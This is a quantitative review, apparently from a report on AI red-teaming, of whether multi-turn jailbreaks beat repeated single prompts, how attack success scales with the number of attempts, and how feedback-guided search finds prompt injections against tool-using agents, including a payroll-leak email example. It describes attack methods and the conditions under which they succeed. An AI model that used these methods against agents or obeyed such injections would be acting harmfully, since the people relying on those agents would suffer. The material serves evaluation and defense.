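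Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often than single prompts because the context of a conversation can trigger failures that single prompts cannot, or mainly because they get more attempts, more feedback and more lenient judges. If the second explanation is right, testers could replace many long conversations with short ones. Most of the evidence comes from chat models without tools, so it applies to agents only indirectly.

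### Evidence that conversation helps

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) had one language model disguise harmful requests and, whenever the target refused, read the refusal and write a follow-up. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 35% of requests with one turn and 86% with up to five. Extra attempts alone could explain the whole gain, because five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%. Reddy and colleagues suggest instead that extended interaction wears down the target's defenses.

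That calculation overestimates how often fresh attempts succeed, because some requests are harder than others and one that has failed once will probably fail again. When Asif and colleagues repeated their tests of GPT-4o, the share of cases with at least one failure rose from 23% after one run to 42% after five. If the runs were independent, it would have reached 73%. Reddy and colleagues report no test of five fresh prompts per request, so their result can't show whether multi-turn attacks do better than the same number of fresh attempts.

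*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with single prompts, counting one try of each and giving the conversations no extra feedback. One language model wrote conversations of two to six turns in advance, and another wrote single prompts with the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, using six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

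The comparison is still biased toward the multi-turn attacks, because the benchmark includes only conversations that had already worked against a panel of models, and the paper describes no such selection for the single prompts. Looking at the categories where single prompts did worst also exaggerates the gain from multiple turns, since some of those low scores will be due to bad luck.

Asif and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of feedback. In long tests of tool-using agents, they compared the usual simulated attacker, which reads each reply, with one that does not. Reading the replies raised the failure rate from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) rose by a factor of between 2 and 2.8 for 12 of the 13 models. They roughly quadrupled for Opus, but that figure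 is probably based on only about ten failures in all. Against GPT-4o, reading the replies helped the attacker about as much as running the test five times instead of once.

Some of this gain may come from more coherent conversations rather than from learning. An attacker that can't see the agent's questions can't answer them, so its conversations were probably less coherent.

### Larger budgets and lenient judges

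In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They first used the settings chosen by each attack's inventors, with up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. The table shows success rates against GPT-5.

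| Attack | Original budget and judge | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With both changes, Chain of Attack fell from first place to third, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions, rose from last to second. The gap between the best and worst attacks shrank from 57 percentage points to 18. Foot-in-the-Door gained little from its larger budget but lost five-sixths of its successes when all three judges had to agree.

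A lenient judge distorts results more when the attack has a larger budget of replies. Many attacks stop as soon as the judge reports a success, so each extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attack that never produces anything harmful would appear to succeed 3% of the time with one reply, 26% with ten and 78% with 50.

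However, requiring three judges to agree can hide real failures if one of them is poor. Song and colleagues scored their conversations with four automatic judges:

| Judge | Success rate, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Success rate, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 83.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.9% | 59.3% |

DeepSeek's model looks slightly less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini when Llama Guard judges the replies, but three times as safe when GPT-4o-mini does. Human labels on a sample of the replies matched GPT-4o-mini's on 91% of those from GPT-4.1-mini but only 13% of those from DeepSeek's model. Llama Guard matched the human labels on 77% of the DeepSeek replies, but it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. A comparison between conversations and single prompts could easily go wrong in the same way, because a judge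 may be reliable on one kind of reply but not the other.

Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other. They showed that budgets and judges distort the rankings, but not that conversation is useless to an attacker. With both the budget and the judge changed, Crescendo still succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether repeated attacks need different plans. X-Teaming draws up a pool of strategies and uses a new one for each run, whereas Crescendo repeats one strategy and relies on randomness in the attacking model's output for variety. Under the same rules for retrying and restarting, Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. Fresh attempts can therefore vary enough to be useful without being planned to differ.

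*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn methods using the same judge and three sets of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single-turn method beat four established multi-turn methods on every set. On gpt-oss-20b, no single-turn method exceeded a 5.5% success rate, while one of those four multi-turn methods reached 27% to 41%. A multi-turn attacker trained for the paper did best overall. Whether an attack needs multiple turns may therefore depend on the target model, at least with current attacks.

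### Most successful conversations are short

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models, with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded, after an average of 3.3 turns, which suggests that most did not need a long build-up of context. Their figures imply that 61% of all attacks had succeeded by the end of turn 5, and that 22% of the rest succeeded in the last three turns. For attacks that had not yet succeeded, the chance of success per turn therefore fell from about 17% over the first five turns to about 8% over the last three.

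Each success took about 6.8 turns, counting turns spent on failed attacks but not exchanges that the attacker discarded and retried. Single prompts would produce as many successes per message if about one in seven worked. Three turns can still contain useful context, so context could be a cause of the successes even in short conversations.

Ozmen and Majumdar also warn against comparing finished conversations by length, because successful attacks stop early while failed ones continue to the limit. In their data, a simple classifier could predict the outcome almost perfectly from features that reflected the number of turns. A tester who overlooked this might conclude that short conversations are more dangerous than long ones.

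### Learning from earlier replies

In each of 945 battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule, for instance by revealing another user's password. The attacker remembered its own attempts, the defender's replies and the scores, but the defender started a new session every round. This separated the effect of the attacker's feedback from the effect of context building up in the defender.

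| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The defender's context never included earlier rounds, so context can't explain the increase, but extra attempts might. Three of the 945 first rounds succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 0.9%. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time, slightly more than the 11.4% observed across all three defenders.

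A smaller experiment compared attackers with and without memory of earlier rounds, giving each 15 attempts per battle. In three of the scenarios, the attacker with memory won 13 of 36 battles, while the one without it won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The difference between the two attackers is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

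The benefit depended heavily on the attacking model, since feedback helps only an attacker that can work out from a refusal what to try next. With memory, Claude Opus won 11 of its 18 battles as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 won only two.

The experiment probably underestimates what fresh attempts can achieve. Without memory, the attacker could not see its own earlier messages, so it may have sent much the same message 15 times. A better comparison would show the attacker what it had already tried but hide the replies and scores.

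Feedback seems to matter more for finding an attack than for carrying it out. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles word for word, three times against each of the three defenders. Against the original defender, 67.2% of the replays succeeded, compared with 11.8% against the other two. The attackers had learned something specific about their target, but once they had, they usually didn't need further feedback.

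A failure that takes many rounds to find may take only one or two messages to reproduce. Developers could therefore reuse the messages that caused the failure as quick regression tests for the same model, but they would need a new search for a different model.

### Does the target need the conversation?

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 jailbreaks that people had carried out over several turns and combined the attacker's messages from each into a single prompt, using three fixed formats.

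| Target | Original conversation | Individual single-prompt formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The last column supports the paper's main claim that single prompts do better, but it compares three single-prompt attempts with one conversation. Unfair comparisons usually favor the conversation instead. Individually, the single-prompt formats beat the original conversation in six of the 12 comparisons and lost in the other six. The single prompts did about as well as the conversations and used 60% fewer tokens on average.

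These targets evidently answered the final request without needing to give the intermediate replies first. But the compressed prompts kept some of the context, since they contained everything the attacker had said, and people had found that wording through conversation. Ha and colleagues note that some tactics, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal, seem to require an actual multi-turn conversation.

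He et al. tested the role of context more directly by removing one earlier exchange from a conversation, keeping the attacker's final message unchanged and having the target answer again. In attacks that had originally succeeded, 47.1% of these removals produced a safe answer.

Nearly half of the earlier exchanges therefore appear to have been necessary. However, the target's answers vary by chance, and an attack that stops at its first success sometimes stops at a lucky answer. Some of the 47.1% would probably have become safe even with nothing removed. Rerunning the target on the full conversations would show how many.

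Context can also help the defender. Jain and colleagues gave some defenders a memory of earlier rounds and varied whether the attacker's instructions were written for a defender with memory. Each cell in the table covers 54 battles with Claude Opus as the attacker.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A new session each round | 57.4% | 31.5% |
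| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

In the first row, memory cut the attacker's success rate by almost half, presumably because a defender that has already received several suspicious requests is more likely to recognize the next one. Most of the drop came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. Successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, and by only two in the other two scenarios combined.

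In the second row, the defender's memory seems to have helped the attacker, although the difference (eight successes against two) could be chance. An attacker that expects a continuing conversation may refer back to earlier exchanges, which would make little sense to a defender that has forgotten them. When the attacker's instructions matched the defender, the attacker did much better against a defender that forgets (57.4%) than against one that remembers (14.8%).

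### An experiment with equal budgets

The evidence is strongest for feedback, which helped when the number of attempts was equal and raised the failure rates of all 13 models in Asif and colleagues' long tests. Extra attempts also increase success rates, and extra attempts and lenient judges together explain much of the difference between published attacks. Context matters for some targets and tactics, but its average effect is unknown and may be negative. No one has proven that conversations reach failures that no series of fresh prompts could find.

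None of these studies varied feedback and context independently on the same cases while keeping the number of attempts equal. An experiment that did so would need four groups:

| | Target forgets earlier messages | Target remembers earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker cannot see replies | Attempts only | Attempts and context |
| Attacker sees replies | Attempts and feedback | Attempts, feedback and context |

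Every group would use the same harmful requests, the same attacking model and the same number of messages per request, say 15. The top-left group would have neither feedback nor context, so its rise in success from the first message to the fifteenth would measure the value of extra attempts. Moving down a column would add feedback, and moving across a row would add context. If context helped only an attacker that also had feedback, the bottom-right group, which has both, would succeed more often than the separate effects predict.

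Several details could bias the result. The attacker should always see its earlier messages so it can avoid repeating itself, and the researchers should tell it correctly whether the target remembers them. The same judge should score all the replies after the attacks have finished, without telling the attacker when to stop, and people should check samples from every group. In the right-hand groups, the researchers should try both one conversation of 15 turns and three of five turns, since many attacks work best when they can restart.

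The researchers should report tokens as well as messages, since late turns in a long conversation cost more.

With 250 requests in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 15% to 25%. It would take 15,000 messages to the target, slightly more than the 13,189 rounds in Jain and colleagues' main test. To apply the result to agents, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with targets that use tools, resetting the environment as well as the conversation whenever an attempt is supposed to start fresh.

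## How quickly do returns fall as testing continues?

A tester who keeps running the same kind of test usually finds a few failures early and then waits longer for each new one. How fast the returns fall depends on how much the failures differ in probability. The best measurements come from fuzzing, where one computer can run millions of tests an hour, but studies of repeated attacks on language models have found a similar pattern.

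### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Both fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code. The largest set contained 263 programs, with four six-hour runs on each. A smaller set contained 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, with 20 six-hour runs on each.

With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. On the 25 vulnerable programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose what one machine exposed in five hours and 40 minutes. But finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of bugs. For the known vulnerabilities, this pattern explained over 97% of the variation in the number found.

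Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by rescaling the time stamps of single-machine runs, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that shared nothing did not do much better than 32 that ignored code coverage, so real returns may fall faster. Returns also fell faster on some programs. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight.

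Returns fall as testing continues because some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose the office assistant has six faults. The most common appears in one run in ten, the next in one in 100, and so on down to one in a million. Adding up each fault's chance of appearing at least once gives the average number of faults found. The last column shows the result if all six faults were equally common.

| Runs | Faults found, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Faults found, all 1 in 1,000 |
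|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

When faults differ in how common they are, the tester has already found the common ones and has little chance of finding the very rare ones, so ten times as many runs put roughly one more fault within reach. When faults are equally common, the tester finds almost all of them at about the same stage. Böhme and Falk accept that their law fails in this case, and also when only one bug is left. Their simulation of 1,000 bugs with widely varying probabilities reproduced the pattern they had measured.

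Böhme and Falk suppose that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month. They put the attacker's chance of finding even one with five million machines, twice Google's number, at 15% or less, but that seems too low. If a hundredfold increase in machines yields five bugs, a doubling should yield 0.75 on average, which makes the chance of finding at least one about even.

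### How likely is the next test to show something new?

A tester doesn't know how rare the remaining faults are, but can use the results so far to estimate the discovery probability, the chance that the next test shows something no earlier test has shown. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, does this with a method ecologists use to estimate how much they have missed after catching some of a rainforest's insects. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the behavior it triggers, such as the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes, corresponds to the insect's species.

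The estimated chance that the next input shows a new species is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If each input triggers a particular species with probability *p*, that species appears exactly once in *n* inputs with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the species first appears on the *n*th input. Summing over all species gives the chance that the *n*th input shows a new one. For large *n*, the chance for the next input is almost the same.

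Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen exactly once | Discovery probability | Time since last new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 18 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 31 seconds |

Discoveries had become about nine times rarer, but the fuzzer's display of the time since the last new path would have made them appear to be speeding up.

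No input had crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the discovery probability. Even when that probability is low, the chance of a crash during a long run can be higher, because the run contains many inputs. Over the following six days, the fuzzer found about 300 more paths, though none crashed the program. The limit also covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

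Estimates that look further ahead are less reliable. After one day, Böhme's method implied that the fuzzer could reach about 5,200 paths in total, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392. This is partly because the fuzzer changes what it samples based on earlier results. Ten minutes into the same campaign, the method predicted that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but it had executed 83.3%.

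A tester of agents could use the same estimate after deciding what counts as a species. If every distinct trajectory is a new species, nearly every run adds one and the discovery probability stays close to 1. The estimate also can't measure the chance of finding a new kind of failure if the only species are "pass" and "fail". A useful definition might combine the tools the agent used, the type of data it handled and the rule it broke, if any. If 2,000 runs showed 40 such combinations exactly once, the next run would have about a 2% chance of showing a new one. If no combination had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic, so the tester would still need an upper limit, such as the one the rule of three gives.

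### Repeated attacks on language models

Attack studies usually have many targets, such as harmful requests that an attacker tries to get a model to fulfil. The attack success rate at *N*, or ASR@N, is the share of targets on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, with small random changes to the text each time. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts succeeded on 41% of the requests and 10,000 on 78%, so a hundredfold increase in effort did not quite double the success rate. For most models, the results followed a power law,

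−ln(ASR@N) ≈ *cN*⁻ᵈ,

where *c* and *d* are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate after 10,000 attempts with text, or 7,200 with images and audio. Their average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

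If each attempt at a target succeeds with probability *θ*, the target survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *θ*)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that individual targets behave this way. A power law appears only in the average across targets, because some are far harder than others.

After *N* attempts, most targets with *θ* well above 1/*N* have been broken and most with *θ* well below 1/*N* have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share with *θ* below 1/*N*. If the share of targets with *θ* below any small value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵃ, the unbroken share falls in proportion to *N*⁻ᵃ. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears if, and essentially only if, the distribution of *θ* has this shape near zero. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in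 the earlier data. It had no group of extremely hard requests, so its success rate rose faster than any power law.

The fuzzing result is closely related, because *N*⁻ᵃ is approximately 1 − *a* ln *N* when *a* ln *N* is small. In that range, doubling the number of attempts breaks about the same number of additional targets each time.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that each target's *θ* comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to *θ*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *θ*)ᵇ⁻¹. A small *a* means that many targets are extremely hard. Averaging (1 − *θ*)ᴺ over this distribution gives the share of targets still unbroken:

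Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *N*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large *N*, the ratio Γ(*b* + *N*)/Γ(*a* + *b* + *N*) is close to *N*⁻ᵃ, so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] *N*⁻ᵃ.

The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on *N*. A tester who has measured the success rate with *n* attempts can therefore eliminate it:

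ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(*n*/*N*)ᵃ.

Suppose 100 attempts on each target break half of the targets, and the fitted value of *a* is 0.4. With ten times as many attempts, the unbroken share falls by a factor of 10⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.40, from 50% to 20%. The forecast is therefore that 1,000 attempts per target would break about 80% of the targets and 10,000 would break 92%. Breaking 99% would take about 1.8 million attempts per target. If all targets were equally hard, 1,000 attempts on each would break 99.9% of them.

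Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 attempts per target, its forecasts of ASR@1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The simpler method treats each target's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that no attack on a target will ever succeed if the first 100 attempts fail. Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, including the least accurate, which was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

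The best attack for one attempt may not be the best for many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but more often by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had broken 93% of the targets and the trained attacker 75%, according to one of the judges.

These curves are meaningful only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 indicates that the attempts were not duplicates. The curves also depend on how the judge defines success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating requests unchanged seemed to succeed on 100% of them when the judge checked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

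### Does the exponent stay fixed?

SABER assumes that *a* is the same at every budget. If it changes, forecasts far beyond the measured range will be wrong.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that jailbreak success grows slowly with the number of attempts, as a power law, when there is no prompt injection. Injected text can make it grow exponentially.

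*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual interpretation of the exponential regime. It adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. Each request has its own barrier to a harmful answer, and each variation of the request adds a further random barrier. In this model, the logarithm of *θ* roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Values of *θ* extremely close to zero are therefore rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the hardest requests produce harmful answers after fewer attempts than SABER predicts.

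In this model, the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts. Biroli measured a rise from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A rising exponent would also explain why most of SABER's forecasts were too low, though other errors could have the same effect.

The benchmark's limited number of requests can explain the exponential regime in Biroli's data. Once attempts have succeeded on nearly all of them, the average depends only on the hardest one, and the chance that every attempt on a single request fails always declines exponentially. When Biroli tested random subsets of the requests, the switch to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, which supports this explanation.

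Every finite benchmark must eventually show this effect, but Halder and colleagues could still be right about prompt injection. An injection that makes even the hardest requests reasonably easy would remove the values of *θ* near zero that produce the power law, and success would grow exponentially however many requests the benchmark had.

Biroli fitted the trap model on up to 100 variations of each of 400 requests and compared its forecasts for up to 10,000 variations with those of the Beta distribution. On two Qwen models, the trap model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution's estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 2.0 on the other. The difference matters little for the overall success rate once 99% of requests have been broken, because doubling the remaining 1% changes that rate by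 only one percentage point. It matters much more to a developer who wants to know whether the last few requests will ever be broken.

The evidence has weaknesses. All the models were small, with three to nine billion parameters. Most of the variations were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the text, although a check with altered characters showed the same structure. The main judge was also poor. In a human audit, only 14% of the responses it had flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The trap model still made better forecasts with the stricter judge's labels, but the exponential regime started at a very different point. For the smaller Qwen model, it began after roughly 100 variations with the main judge and would begin after an estimated 20,000 with the stricter one.

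Attack success can also follow other curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* plots it against the attacker's computing resources and fits a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then flattens.

A forecast for ten times the measured number of attempts therefore seems reasonable if the attack, the targets and the judge stay the same. Forecasts much further ahead depend heavily on the exponent. In the example where 100 attempts break half of the targets, exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 give similar forecasts for 1,000 attempts, 75% and 84%. But breaking 99% of the targets would take an estimated 46 million attempts with the first exponent and 250,000 with the second. A tester who has made only 100 attempts per target could easily misjudge the exponent by 0.2, and if Biroli is right, the exponent will change anyway.

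### New scenarios or more repeats?

Agents' failures also cluster, as Asif and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-4o showed. For four other models they tested, the table gives the share of scenario-attack combinations that failed at least once. The last column shows what that share would be after ten runs if every combination were equally likely to fail and the runs were independent.

| Model | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs, equal risks |
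|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 22% | 28% | 35% | 75% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 74% | 81% | 87% | 100% |

If every combination had carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed at least once on 14% of them after five runs, instead of 8%. A Beta distribution of risk across combinations, with *a* = 0.054 and *b* = 1.75, reproduces all four of Sol's figures. It predicts that the share would reach about 21% after 100 runs, but this is at best a rough guess because the published percentages are coarse.

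A tester with a fixed budget is more likely to find a new failure by running a new scenario than by rerunning an old one, because a scenario that has already passed several times is probably one of the safer ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the first run of a scenario has a 3% chance of exposing a failure. Runs six to ten together expose another 3%, an average of 0.6% per run, which is a fifth of the first run's rate.

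But new scenarios take effort to write. The next table shows how many failing scenarios a tester would find in GPT-5.6 Sol with a budget equal to 1,000 runs. Each combination counts as one scenario.

| Cost of writing a scenario | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| As much as 5 runs | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| As much as 20 runs | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

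If writing scenarios uses none of the testing budget, it is best to run each one once. If writing one uses as much of the budget as five runs, five repeats are the best of the four options, and the best number rises as scenarios use more. A language model can generate scenarios with little of the budget, which favors new ones, but only if they differ substantially from the old ones, because near-copies will mostly behave like repeats.

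Repeated runs are also necessary when an attacker can try again. From a single run of each scenario, a tester would estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 3% of them, but an attacker who tries each one ten times could expect to succeed on 11%. Repeated runs are also useful for checking a repair. If a scenario used to fail in one run out of ten, the tester needs 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen.

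Running each scenario twice also gives a first indication of whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. If the Beta distribution fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol is right, running 500 scenarios twice would expose about 24 failing scenarios, compared with 30 from running 1,000 scenarios once. About six of the 24 would fail both times, whereas fewer than one would do so on average if every scenario had the same 3% risk of failing on each run.

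## Can feedback and decomposition shorten the search?

A tester who records only whether each run failed learns nothing from a run that nearly failed. Feedback about near misses can make a search much shorter, just as a combination lock is faster to open if each dial clicks at the right number. Decomposition, which divides a test or a failure into parts, can also shorten the search. Both have helped testers of AI agents, although much of the reported improvement came from better-written attacks.

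### What partial progress is worth

Suppose an email makes the office assistant leak a payroll file only if the assistant accepts the instruction, finds the file and sends it to an outsider. If one wording in 20 gets the assistant past each stage, one in 8,000 gets it past all three. A tester who can see only whether the file leaked therefore needs 8,000 runs on average to find a wording that works.

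Now suppose the tester can see how far the assistant got and writes each new email by changing the best one so far. If every change has an even chance of undoing each stage already reached, the three stages take 20, 40 and 80 runs, or 140 in all. A tester who can save the assistant's state after each stage and continue from there needs only 60 partial runs.

With ten stages, the search takes an average of about 10 trillion runs without feedback, 20,460 runs when the best email is kept, and 200 partial runs when states are saved. In this example, keeping the best email still leaves the number of runs growing exponentially with the number of stages, because more progress can be lost in a longer chain.

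### When only success or failure is visible

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompt injections using only whether each attack worked. It tries each injection template on many combinations of user task and attacker goal, which turns these yes-or-no results into a graded score. The score is the template's success rate plus a bonus for succeeding on combinations where earlier templates had failed.

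The search begins with templates collected from earlier research and online sources. It arranges them in a tree that links each template to the one it came from, then picks templates that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. A small language model rewrites or combines them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, the search produced 30 new templates in ten iterations and ran each on a sample of the tasks.

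AgentDojo's handcrafted attack succeeded on 38% of tasks against an agent based on o3-mini. The starting templates reached 63% and the search raised this to 71%, so the starting templates accounted for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained over the handcrafted attack. On a benchmark of web tasks, where the search produced 100 templates against GPT-4o, the corresponding rates were 36%, 54% and 70%. Some of the rise during the search probably came from extra attempts, since trying more templates gives more chances to break a task. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the guided selection with random choice, the success rate improved markedly more slowly.

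The search also adapted its attacks to one target model. On the same AgentDojo tasks, the templates developed against o3-mini and the handcrafted attack each succeeded 22% of the time against GPT-4o. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the templates succeeded 3% of the time and the handcrafted attack 12%.

### Feedback from tool calls

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that code coverage, which many fuzzers use, is a poor guide for testing agents because an agent can run the same code while doing different things. VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead. If a run produces a new sequence, the search keeps the injected text that caused it. It makes more variations of that text if the run also used a new tool or moved between two tools in a new way. A language model writes each variation after reading the failed text and the tool calls that followed.

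Each search on AgentDojo covered one user task and an average of 8.7 attacker goals, with a limit of 100 runs, or about 11 per goal. AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a simpler black-box fuzzer as a baseline, with the same limit. It kept every variation and mutated each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring or tree search. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the goals and the baseline achieved 37.7%. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% against 36.8%) and Qwen3-235B (81.7% against 67.6%).

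The baseline also lacked VeriGrey's way of writing attacks, which presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by removing one feature at a time:

| Version, tested on GPT-4.1 | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
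| Without the link to the user's task | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |

Better-written attacks therefore contributed more than feedback. But feedback doubled the success rate on hard goals, which typically need more steps. This is as we would expect from the payroll example, since knowing about partial progress shortens the search more when there are more stages.

A weak search can also make a defense look better than it is. On a subset of AgentDojo, repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced the baseline's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but reduced VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%.

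Zhang and colleagues then tested Gemini CLI, a widely used coding agent, on ten attacker goals with an average of ten runs per goal. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline six. For one goal, the agent tried the attack twice and failed, but each attempt used a new command, and a later attempt worked. Neither method achieved the remaining goal, which required the agent to install a missing program first. No run took that step, so there was no progress for tool-call feedback to reward.

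### Sharing what works between searches

*T-MAP* (2026) looks for requests that lead an agent to complete a harmful task. It stores the best prompt found for each of the 64 combinations of eight kinds of harm and eight attack styles. To improve a stored prompt, a language model examines why it failed and why a prompt from another combination worked. The model also uses a record of which tool calls have followed one another successfully.

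The main experiment used GPT-5-mini in five environments, including email, a web browser and a file system. The table gives the average share of cells in which the best prompt led the agent to complete the harm.

| Method | Prompts per environment | Cells with completed harm |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 64 | 1.9% |
| Independent attempts | 300 | 10.0% |
| Each cell refined from its own trajectories | 300 | 15.6% |
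| Successful prompts adapted to other cells, without trajectories | 300 | 32.5% |
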